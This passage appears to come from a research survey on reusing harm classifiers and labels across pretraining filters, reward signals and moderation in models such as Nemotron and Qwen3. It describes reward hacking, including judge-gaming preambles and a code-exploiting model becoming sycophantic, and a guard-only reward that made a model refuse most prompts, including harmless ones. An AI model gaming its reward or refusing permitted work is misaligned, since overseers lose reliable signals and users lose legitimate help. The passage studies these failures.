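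OpenAI also used its usage policies, which govern how customers may use a model, to filter pretraining data, so it reused at least part of a taxonomy across moderation and pretraining. This does not show that the pretraining filter and the moderation system shared labels or weights, because two classifiers can follow the same method and policy but be trained on different examples.

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, describes a more direct kind of reuse. To remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from the pretraining data, OpenAI reused its filters from GPT-4o. The filters could therefore miss the same dangerous documents both times. They cover a much narrower subject than Jigsaw's labels, and reusing them does not affect how either model learns about insults or slurs.

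### One taxonomy for reward, moderation and evaluation

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, is the clearest case of one taxonomy used at several stages. It sorts harmful answers into 19 categories. The researchers used the labeled data to train a moderation model, which flags harmful answers, and two models that guide reinforcement learning. The reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and the cost model scores how harmful it is. Training is meant to raise the first score while holding down the second. An evaluation uses the same categories, so these models and the test could all miss a kind of harm outside the 19.

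PKU-SafeRLHF is a research project rather than a product. It documents shared labels in post-training and moderation, but it has no pretraining filter because it starts with models that other organizations had pretrained.

### The safety data in NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA reused a safety dataset, Nemotron Content Safety v2, at two stages of training Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with about 30 billion parameters. The dataset contains requests labeled safe or unsafe. NVIDIA took requests of both kinds and added unsafe ones from three other datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, it taught the model to refuse unsafe requests or, in cases of self-harm, to recommend a helpline. NVIDIA used a content-safety classifier to screen the sample answers and removed the unsafe ones.

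NVIDIA used the same datasets to train the reward model. Five open models generated candidate answers, and NVIDIA paired a preferred answer with a rejected one for each request.

| Label on the request | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A safe answer, such as a refusal | A harmful answer |
| Safe | A direct answer that the classifier passed | An unnecessary refusal |

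Some of the harmful answers came from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. NVIDIA found others by giving the models the unsafe requests directly and using a classifier to pick out the harmful replies.

An error in the dataset's labels can therefore affect the model twice. Suppose an annotator wrongly marked a nurse's question about a fatal drug dose as unsafe. The fine-tuning data would present a refusal as the correct answer, and the reward model would learn to score a refusal higher than an answer. NVIDIA also trains guard models on this dataset, so a guard model placed in front of Nemotron might block the question as well. The model, reward model and guard model would then give consistent results only because all three had learned from the same label.

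The classifier can also carry an error from one stage to the next. If it misses a certain kind of harmful answer, such answers can stay in the fine-tuning data. They would also be missing from the rejected answers that NVIDIA used the classifier to find, so the reward model would get fewer examples of what to penalize. The jailbreaks reduce this problem because they are a second source of harmful answers.

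NVIDIA does not name the classifier or state whether it used the same one both times, so it is unclear how closely the stages depend on one another. If it used a guard model trained on Content Safety v2, the request labels and the answer checks would come from the same annotation. Using another organization's guard model, such as Llama Guard, would introduce a second definition of harm.

For its successor, Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA kept the core prompts from all four datasets, added prompts on unnecessary refusals, demographic bias and copyright, and covered more kinds of jailbreak. *Nemotron 3 Super* also describes a new step that uses the labels more fully. NVIDIA chose a type of response for each prompt based on its annotated harm category, its other metadata and the predictions of small auxiliary classifiers, including some that detect a risk of self-harm. The model might have to offer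 a helpline, refuse with a short explanation, or answer only the harmless part of a request.

The annotated category can now influence how the model responds as well as whether it refuses. This is an improvement if the category is right, because a person in crisis and a person asking for a weapon need different replies. It also makes gaps in the taxonomy matter more. If there is no category for a child who reports abuse, choosing a suitable type of response depends on the metadata and auxiliary classifiers, and on whether the set of response types includes one. Finally, NVIDIA removed unsafe answers with a content-moderation classifier, which it again does not name.

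NVIDIA also reused prompts from the fine-tuning data in reinforcement learning. To make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, NVIDIA had an automated attacker rewrite these prompts and kept the rewrites that most often defeated an early version of the model. This process finds new ways of asking for a harmful answer, but it starts from the kinds of harm that the fine-tuning data already covered.

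The reward model for Nemotron 3 Super may depend less on the classifier than the one for the earlier Nemotron 3 Nano. Nano's reward model was trained on data that included the safety pairs described above. For Super's, NVIDIA lists two public sets of preference data and some newer human preferences, but not the safety pairs. NVIDIA also trained Super's reward model to follow written principles, including some on safety. If those principles differ from the guideline behind the classifier, Super learned from two definitions of harm, while Nano may have learned from one.

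### Guard models that learn from the same labels

Guard models from different developers can also learn from the same labels. GLiGuard, for example, was trained on labels from WildGuard's training data, most of which came from GPT-4. GPT-4's classification of a borderline request can therefore influence both guard models, despite their different designs. A developer who used GLiGuard as an output filter and WildGuard as the judge could easily mistake the judge for an independent check.

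The reclaimed slurs from Chance and Chang's test, all of which WildGuard flagged, could help test for such a connection. If GLiGuard also flagged them and a guard model with unrelated labels did not, the shared labels would be the likely cause. If GLiGuard did not flag them, the cause would more probably be WildGuard's training process or its base model.

### No documented case of one classifier at every stage

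None of these documents describes a single classifier that filters a model's pretraining text, supplies its reward signal and screens its answers after release. Qwen3Guard comes close, since the Qwen team used it in reinforcement learning and designed it to screen live answers, but its technical report does not present it as a pretraining filter. PKU-SafeRLHF uses shared labels for reward, moderation and evaluation. In the Nemotron models, the documented reuse is in post-training.

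Limited compute is one reason to expect different classifiers at different stages. A pretraining filter has to process trillions of tokens. Ai2 used FastText to detect toxicity, and it used simple text patterns to detect personal information because running a model-based detector over the whole corpus was impractical. Guard models often have billions of parameters, so running one on a large part of the web would take far more compute than running it on one conversation, which is practical.

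Despite this cost, a developer can reuse labels by training a small classifier for web pages and a large one for conversations on the same annotated examples. Full reuse is therefore more likely to happen through shared labels than through a shared classifier. Shared labels are also harder for an outsider to notice, because the two classifiers would have different names, sizes and scores.

The lack of a documented case is also weak evidence that none exists. Soldaini and colleagues could find almost nothing about the pretraining data of Anthropic's Claude. NVIDIA publishes far more than most developers, including much of its training data and code, but its reports do not identify the classifier that screened the safety answers.

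## The classifier as a pretraining filter

A developer who filters pretraining data runs a harm classifier over the whole corpus, picks a threshold, and usually removes the text that scores above it. The developer can instead tag or rewrite that text.

### Removing, tagging and rewriting

A developer can save compute by running a simpler check before the classifier. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this approach to remove text on biological threats. They searched each document for technical terms from a list, and 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents passed. In the final phase of training, the list flagged 9.36 percent of the documents. In one version of that phase, a classifier then reviewed the flagged documents and cleared nearly half of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the compute that went into training the model.

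A filter can also work on units smaller than a document. Ai2's filter deleted single sentences from Dolma, and Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They wanted a model with little medical knowledge but normal knowledge of biology. They either left the flagged tokens in place as context without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did.

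In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tagged some harmful text instead of removing it. They inserted a marker into the flagged passages, so the model learned to predict the marker along with the text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure favors continuations in which the marker is unlikely.

The researchers also had a language model rewrite harmful pages as safer, educational text, which produced a corpus of 100 billion tokens. One web page, about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. The published part of the conversation connects lynching with racism but leaves out the place and the date.

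*DETER* (2026) describes a harsher method that uses flagged text to train the model to be worse at predicting it. The method removes the highest-scoring 20 percent of the corpus and trains the model against the top 5 percent.

| Treatment of flagged text | Effect of a wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| Remove | The model never trains on the harmless text |
| Tag | The model trains on it but learns to associate it with harm |
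| Rewrite | The model trains on another model's version of it |
| Train against | Training makes the model worse at predicting it |

A miss has the same result under all four treatments: the harmful text stays in the corpus as ordinary training data.

### How a filter changes a dialect's share of the corpus

Suppose a dialect makes up a share *s* of a corpus. If a filter removes a fraction *r* of the dialect's documents and a fraction *R* of all documents, the dialect's new share is *s*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *R*). The share falls whenever *r* is larger than *R*.

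C4, a widely used public corpus of English web pages, shows how large the effect can be. Its makers removed every page containing any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) compared the corpus with and without this step, using a model that estimates which variety of English a page most resembles. Each variety's share before filtering is calculated from the paper's removal rates and final shares.

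| Variety of English | Share before | Removed | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.113% | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 0.124% | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 97.7% | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 2.06% | 7.2% | 2.04% |

The list removed about 6.3 percent of all pages but 42 percent of those in African American English. The share of African American English in the corpus fell from 0.113 percent to 0.113 × 0.58 / 0.937 = 0.07 percent, a drop of 38 percent. A developer who looked only at the total removed would miss this drop, because nearly the whole corpus is white-aligned English.

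These removal rates include pages that were harmful. If, for example, 5 percent of the pages in each variety were harmful and the list caught all of them, it would also have removed 39 percent of the harmless pages in African American English and 1.3 percent of those in white-aligned English.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count and got a similar result: 447,032 pages in African American English without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37 percent. But when three native speakers checked a sample of the pages that the model had labeled as African American English, they saw features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

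The percentages are therefore rough, but the direction of the bias probably holds. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most were more likely to keep white-aligned text than African American English. *What Are They Filtering Out?* also reports that filters reduced harmful content but made groups that are vulnerable to discrimination even less well represented.

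### Effects on toxic output and on recognizing toxicity

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. Each model then generated 25 continuations of each prompt in a large set. The last two columns show how often at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

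| Filter threshold | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Filtering clearly lowered the scores, but the model still produced some toxic output even when trained only on documents scoring 0.05 or below. This strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, about as bad as an unfiltered model a third of its size.

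The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Filtering also made the models worse at predicting tweets, more so for those in African American English than for those in white-aligned English. A classifier built on the strictest model's internal representations was slightly worse at detecting toxicity, with an F1 score of 0.73 instead of 0.78.

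Human raters also found that filtering had reduced toxicity on average, but their ratings often differed from Perspective's for the texts it scored highest. After the strongest measures, which combined several methods, they judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. Among continuations scoring above 0.5 from the most strictly filtered model, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". The rates in the table's last row are therefore probably too high.

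Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested recognition of toxic text more thoroughly. They pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on text filtered at Perspective thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, then fine-tuned each model to detect toxicity. The models pretrained on the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at detecting it. The best detectors came from an inverse filter, which removed the 8 percent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

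The extra training on detection did not make up for what the ordinary filters had removed. If a developer builds a guard model or a judge from a filtered base model, the new classifier may therefore be weak at recognizing the kind of text that the old one removed.

Filtering at 0.3 also lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7 percent. Longpre and colleagues note that this may be because the filter removed 39 percent of the data. But the inverse filter also removed some data, and it raised performance by 1.7 percent.

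At a threshold of 0.5, Longpre and colleagues removed 24 percent of C4, whereas Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6 percent of C4 scored that high. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, but the list removes too few pages to account for the gap. Differences in how each team scored long documents might explain more of it.

Toxicity labels can cause similar damage after pretraining. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used comments from a Jigsaw dataset to steer an already trained model, GPT-2, away from toxic text. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

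Xu and colleagues blame the labels, which link both African American English and identity words with toxicity. A developer who used the same labels to filter training data and then to steer the model could harm the same groups at both stages.

Yes-or-no labels also make it hard to separate text that promotes harm from text that discusses it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sort web pages into safe, topical and toxic. For example, a page on suicide prevention is topical, while one that romanticizes suicide is toxic. They estimate that 2.1 to 4.1 percent of the text in web corpora is toxic and 3.4 to 10.6 percent is topical. A filter that removed both would probably remove more discussion of harm than harmful text.

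On 491 pages that experts had labeled, Perspective caught 51 percent of the toxic ones, and a GPT-4o prompt written by Mendu and colleagues caught 79 percent. The test favors their prompt because it follows their taxonomy, which includes misinformation and illegal activities that Perspective was not built to cover. Even with a third label, their classifiers made many of their errors on pages that merely reported hateful statements or violence.

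### Safety Pretraining's proposed standard

Maini and colleagues trained a small safety classifier on 10,000 examples that a GPT-4 model had scored for harmfulness. They released it as a potential "de-facto standard" for filtering later corpora. If other developers adopt it, one model's judgments on those examples will influence many training sets, as Jigsaw's labels did through Dolma and the Common Pile.

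In their own project, Maini and colleagues scored each text with both this classifier and a larger language model and used the higher score. This misses fewer harmful texts but wrongly flags more harmless ones. They used the scores to guide several treatments of the data, including the rewriting described above. They also turned high-scoring pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. A harmful page that scored too low would therefore be neither rewritten nor turned into a refusal dialogue.

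One proposal is to publish a report card with every dataset, giving the dataset's safety scores and how often each kind of harm appears in it. If the scores came from the same classifier that filtered the data, any harmful page it missed would also count as safe on the card.

Together, these treatments cut the success rate of attacks on their model from 38.8 percent to 8.4 percent, but these figures do not show how much of the drop came from filtering. O'Brien and colleagues later tested several of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

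### Filters for dangerous knowledge

Some filters target a narrow body of knowledge instead of toxicity in general. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested a filter for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers scored every document, removed those above a threshold, and pretrained models from scratch on equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered documents.

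Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed one third of the 8.7 points that the model had scored above chance. Scores on tests of general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly.

The method came from earlier work on constitutional classifiers, which screen the inputs and outputs of deployed models for violations of a written constitution. Chen and colleagues do not report using the same weights or constitution as a deployed classifier, so their experiment shows that pretraining filters and deployed classifiers can share a method, but not that they share a definition of harm.

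Chen and colleagues compared six ways of building the classifier. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when they added a prompted classifier as a second step in the filter, a language model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the test of hazardous knowledge than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the synthetic documents they used to test the classifiers differed too much from real pretraining text.

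The researchers generated the harmful test documents from WMDP questions and used WMDP again to test the finished models, so both checks could miss hazardous knowledge outside that benchmark. They also read samples of the flagged text and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. Reading flagged text can reveal wrongful flags, but not harmful text that the classifier missed.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why filtering may work better for knowledge than for toxicity. Facts about biological weapons are precise and appear in few documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. Toxic behavior requires no such facts, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text.

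Rathi and Radford's results on medicine support it. Token filtering made their largest model as much worse at predicting medical text as cutting the training compute by a factor of 7,000 would have. For document filtering, the factor was about 30.

They also trained these models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model that had seen blank markers in place of medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many general ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused medical and general questions at similar rates.

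Filtered models that had lost medical knowledge could still recognize medical text. Rathi and Radford suggest that they only had to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, the models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. Toxicity is harder to recognize this way because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless text.

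### What filtered models can still learn

A model can get harmful information from unfiltered sources. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers to questions about biological threats, and the models answered well. A chatbot with a search tool could similarly retrieve what the filter removed from its training data.

Models can also produce harmful output without training on harmful examples. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained without any unsafe images still produced them, and later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate further. Language models may behave differently, but Welbl and colleagues also found some toxic output with their strictest filter.

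Toxic training data can even be useful. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. More 4chan text made the base models better at detecting toxicity, but it also made their output more toxic until Li and colleagues applied further treatment.

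The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts. Steering means shifting a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
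| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |

Li and colleagues found that models trained on more toxic text represent toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier to suppress without disturbing other abilities. The advantage was large for steering and preference training but small for supervised fine-tuning. Under steering, it shrank when 4chan supplied more than 10 percent of the data. The models were small and the study scored their output with Perspective, so the best proportion of toxic text for a commercial model is unknown. The results weaken the case for removing all toxic text if developers plan careful post-training. They do not apply to instructions for making weapons, which developers filter out so that the model never learns them.

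### The cost of restoring removed text

A new pretraining run to restore wrongly removed text can take a lot of compute. For example, pretraining Beam took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, or about three million GPU-hours, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the cheaper option, further training. After they trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, the models still knew less about the subject than an unfiltered one. This training used less than 0.06 percent as much data as the original training and took about 17 hours on two GPUs. A developer with more text could probably restore more of the missing knowledge. Good text may be harder to obtain than computing time, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000.

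Besides the lasting weakness in detecting toxicity, Longpre and colleagues found evidence closer to the problem of wrongful flags. Models pretrained on text from different years than a task covered stayed worse at it, even after fine-tuning on examples from the right year. The timing of new data may matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports benefits from adding safety data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

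None of these experiments tested restoring harmless dialect text that a filter had wrongly removed, so the effort required is unknown. A developer who kept the removed documents and their scores could at least avoid collecting them again. Restoring the text would affect only the models that the developer trained later. Copies of the filtered model that people had already downloaded, and any models built from it, would still have the same gaps.

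## The classifier as a reward signal

In reinforcement learning, developers have used harm classifiers to shape rewards in three ways. They have turned the classifier's score into a reward or penalty, trained a cost model and limited the average cost, or used a classifier to sort the answer pairs that train a reward model.

### Three routes from a classifier to a reward

The simplest method is to use the classifier's output directly as a reward or penalty. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the safety reward for an answer is the guard model's probability for "safe" divided by its combined probability for "safe" and "unsafe". This gives a number between 0 and 1, so an answer that narrowly passes gets a lower reward than one that passes easily.

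The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its own classifier to provide a safety reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the classifier was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe under set guidelines. It scores the model's written reasoning as well as the final answer. DeepSeek put each general prompt in either a safety set or a helpfulness set, and only that set's reward applies, so the safety classifier never scores a harmful answer to a prompt in the helpfulness set.

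*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced the cost-model approach, which maximizes the average helpfulness reward *r* while keeping the average harm cost *c* at or below a limit *d*. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes this as maximizing the average of *r* − λ(*c* − *d*), where the algorithm adjusts the weight λ during training. While the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, which increases the penalty for harmful answers.

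The limit applies to the average, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method does not formally guarantee that the finished model will meet even this limit.

A cost model can learn more than yes-or-no safety labels contain. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes its training objective, which combines those labels with comparisons of which answer in a pair is safer. If an annotator labels both answers safe but considers one worse, the comparison still trains the model to give the worse one a higher cost.

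NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the most indirect route, in which a classifier helps sort safe and harmful answers into pairs. The reward model trained on these pairs is a large language model that reasons about two answers, scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and ranks them. The classifier affects training only to the extent that the reward model generalizes from the pairs. Its influence is weaker than a direct penalty's, but harder to trace.

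### What a penalty does to missed harm

Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. They measure this drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(*π*/*π*₀) over the new model's answers. Here *π*₀ is an answer's probability before training and *π* its probability afterward. Training then maximizes the average of

*r* − β log(*π*/*π*₀),

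where β is the price of drift. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so *r* − β log(*π*/*π*₀) must be the same for every answer. Solving for *π* gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/β).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same formula as an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

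Suppose 80 percent of a model's answers to a set of prompts are harmless, 15 percent are harmful and flagged, and 5 percent are harmful and missed. A flagged answer loses 3β of reward, and nothing else affects the reward. The penalty multiplies the weight of flagged answers by exp(−3), or about 0.05, which leaves weights of 80, 0.75 and 5. Dividing each weight by their sum, 85.75, gives the new shares.

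| Kind of answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80% | 93.3% |
| Harmful and flagged | 15% | 0.9% |
| Harmful and missed | 5% | 5.8% |
| All harmful answers | 20% | 6.7% |

The penalty is worth having because it cuts total harm by two thirds. But the share of harm that comes from answers the classifier misses rises from 25 percent to 87 percent. This can happen without the model deliberately evading the classifier. The formula leaves the relative probabilities of unpenalized answers unchanged, so missed harmful answers gain probability at the same rate as harmless ones.

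Doubling the penalty to 6β lowers total harm only from 6.7 to 5.9 percent, and no penalty can bring it below 5/85, which is also about 5.9 percent. If a better classifier caught half of the harmful answers now missed, the original penalty would lower total harm to 4.0 percent.

A cost limit has the same problem. If the algorithm raises λ until only 1 percent of answers are flagged, it stops at a penalty of about 2.9β. The model then satisfies the limit even though 6.8 percent of its answers are harmful.

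The penalty reduces harmless answers just as sharply when the classifier flags them by mistake. Suppose that 8 of the 80 percentage points of harmless answers treat a reclaimed slur as a friendly greeting, and the classifier flags them. The 3β penalty cuts their share of all answers from 8 percent to 0.5 percent.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and can adjust each answer separately. Real networks use the same weights for all their answers, so training against the harmful answers that the classifier flags can also change the probability of the ones it misses.

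### Over-optimization

In this example, a larger penalty always reduces total harm, if only slightly. In practice, training too hard on a reward can make a model worse. A reward model only approximates what its developers want, so the model being trained can learn to give answers that score well without being better. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and optimized language models against the proxies. As the language models moved further from their starting point, the gold score rose and then fell.

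For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score follows *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. By this formula, the gain peaks and then falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Penalizing KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

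In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that training a language model on preference pairs can also lead to over-optimization, even without a separate reward model. The same formula fit their results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues tested how much additional preference data helps. They varied the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, all labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log *M*. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only 40 percent. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a language model, and they used no human preferences.

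These studies measure the gap between a reward model's scores and the judgments of whoever labeled its data. More labels can narrow that gap, but they will not correct an omission in the labeling guideline.

DeepSeek saw over-optimization in a large production model. When it trained with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards, including the safety reward, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement learning stage.

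The shortcut can be as simple as a choice of words. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote prompts to raise a judge's score. It added a fixed preamble full of the judge's preferred terms to every explanation, which raised the score without adding substance.

A harm classifier with a continuous score could create a similar incentive. Suppose a harmful answer in cautious, polite language gets a "safe" probability of 0.99, while a frank and harmless answer about drugs gets 0.70. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer relative to the harmless one by exp(2.9), or about 18. In this case, giving the reward more weight increases that factor.

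### Qwen3Guard's experiment on Qwen3-4B

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment in which the Qwen team used a guard model as the reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer directly (non-thinking mode) or write out its reasoning first (thinking mode). The training prompts were harmful requests, some of them jailbreaks, from the public dataset WildJailbreak.

The team generated eight answers to each prompt and dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 samples for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode. If Qwen3Guard judged the answers, any prompt for which it missed every harmful answer would have counted as all safe and been dropped from training.

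The team compared two rewards. In the table, *W* is a helpfulness score from WorldPM, a separate reward model, and "min" means the lower of two numbers.

| Qwen3Guard's verdict | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or answer | 0 | min(−10, *W*) |
| Safe refusal | 1 | min(−5, *W*) |
| Any other safe answer | 1 | *W* |

With the guard-only reward, a refusal scores as high as a useful answer. The hybrid reward caps refusals at −5 and unsafe answers at −10, so the model scores highest when it gives a helpful answer that the guard classifies as safe.

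The team tested the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. It graded the responses with the language model Qwen3-235B and the guard model WildGuard to avoid using the classifier that had supplied the reward. It also used WildGuard to count refusals.

| Mode and training | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Safe according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
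| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Non-thinking, hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| Thinking, original | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

The guard-only model became almost perfectly safe by refusing nearly everything in the test. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the non-thinking model must have refused at least 64 percent of the harmless ones, even if it refused every harmful one. The refusals apparently did not spread far beyond prompts like these, because the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, fell only from 9.5 to 8.5 percent.

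The hybrid reward raised that win rate to 10.7 percent and nearly eliminated refusals. But in thinking mode, it lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 55.9 to 51.2 percent.

After training, the two judges gave very different estimates of the hybrid model's safety in non-thinking mode. WildGuard marked 1.9 percent of its answers unsafe and Qwen3-235B marked 13.5 percent, about seven times as many. Before training, the figures were 35.3 and 52.5 percent, a difference of only 1.5 times. If Qwen3-235B flagged everything that WildGuard did, then the share of its flags that WildGuard did not flag rose from 33 percent before training to 86 percent after it. This resembles the worked example, in which training removes most of the flagged harm and leaves mainly harm that a classifier missed.

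Refusals produce no such gap, because both judges count them as safe. But the hybrid model rarely refused. About 90 percent of the test prompts were harmful, so it must have given most of the harmful ones some other kind of answer. Whether such an answer counts as safe depends much more on the definition of harm.

The gap could mean that Qwen3-235B is too strict, or that WildGuard misses some of the same harm that Qwen3Guard misses. The threshold for a safe answer may also have changed between the two rewards. The guard-only reward counted answers that Qwen3Guard labeled "controversial" as not safe, but the technical report does not specify how the hybrid reward treated them.

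Qwen3-235B is also not fully independent of the reward, since a related Qwen model helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. It was still the stricter judge in every comparison. But if it misses some of the same unsafe responses as Qwen3Guard, the hybrid model may be less safe than even the lower figure of 86.5 percent suggests.

### Mixed rewards, human preferences and generalization

A definition is harder to lock in if other parts of training can correct it. Most developers combine several rewards, but a second reward helps only if it penalizes the harm the classifier missed. The next table extends the worked example with a second reward that raises or lowers the score of every harmful answer by β.

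| Second reward | Harmful and missed | All harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Favors harmful answers by β | 14.2% | 16.3% |
| Penalizes harmful answers by β | 2.2% | 2.6% |

A helpfulness reward can easily favor harmful answers, because they do what the user asked. In the Qwen experiment, a harmful answer that the guard missed would keep its full helpfulness score, while a refusal would get at most −5. Adding the helpfulness reward solved the refusal problem, but it may also have increased the reward for harmful answers that the guard missed.

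A reward model could learn the penalty in the last row from human preferences if people reject harmful answers that the classifier passes. NVIDIA mixed its safety pairs with two sets of human preference data, so its reward model could learn from such rejections. But people comparing answers for helpfulness may prefer the one that complies with a harmful request.

The annotation design affects which of these happens. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as single preferences that weigh both. Separate preferences let a developer control the trade-off, but then only the harmlessness data can correct for missed harm. A single preference lets an annotator reject a harmful answer even if no category covers it.

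Preferences can also come from a model. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by DeepSeek-V3. A reward model trained this way may reflect a different definition of harm from the safety classifier's, but it includes no human judgment of what the classifier missed.

The Qwen results offer weak evidence that training may also generalize to harm that the classifier misses. If Qwen3-235B again flagged everything that WildGuard did, the share of non-thinking answers that only Qwen3-235B flagged fell from 17.2 to 11.6 percent. The formula would predict a rise if the reward had not penalized these answers. But Qwen3Guard may have flagged many of them during training, so the drop might be a direct effect of the penalty.

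Generalization can also be harmful. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to exploit a reward for code. The model also became more sycophantic, or more inclined to flatter or agree with users, although no reward encouraged this. A model that learns to exploit gaps in a harm classifier might similarly become worse in ways unrelated to harm categories.

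### What retraining costs

Correcting a reward costs far less than repeating pretraining. DeepSeek puts the R1 training phase at 41,000 GPU-hours, or $82,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is a little over 1 percent of the GPU-hours used for Beam's pretraining, although the two models are not directly comparable. DeepSeek used the safety reward only near the end, so a developer who had saved an earlier version could repeat just the last steps. The $82,000 does not include wages or the cost of relabeling answers to 106,000 prompts.

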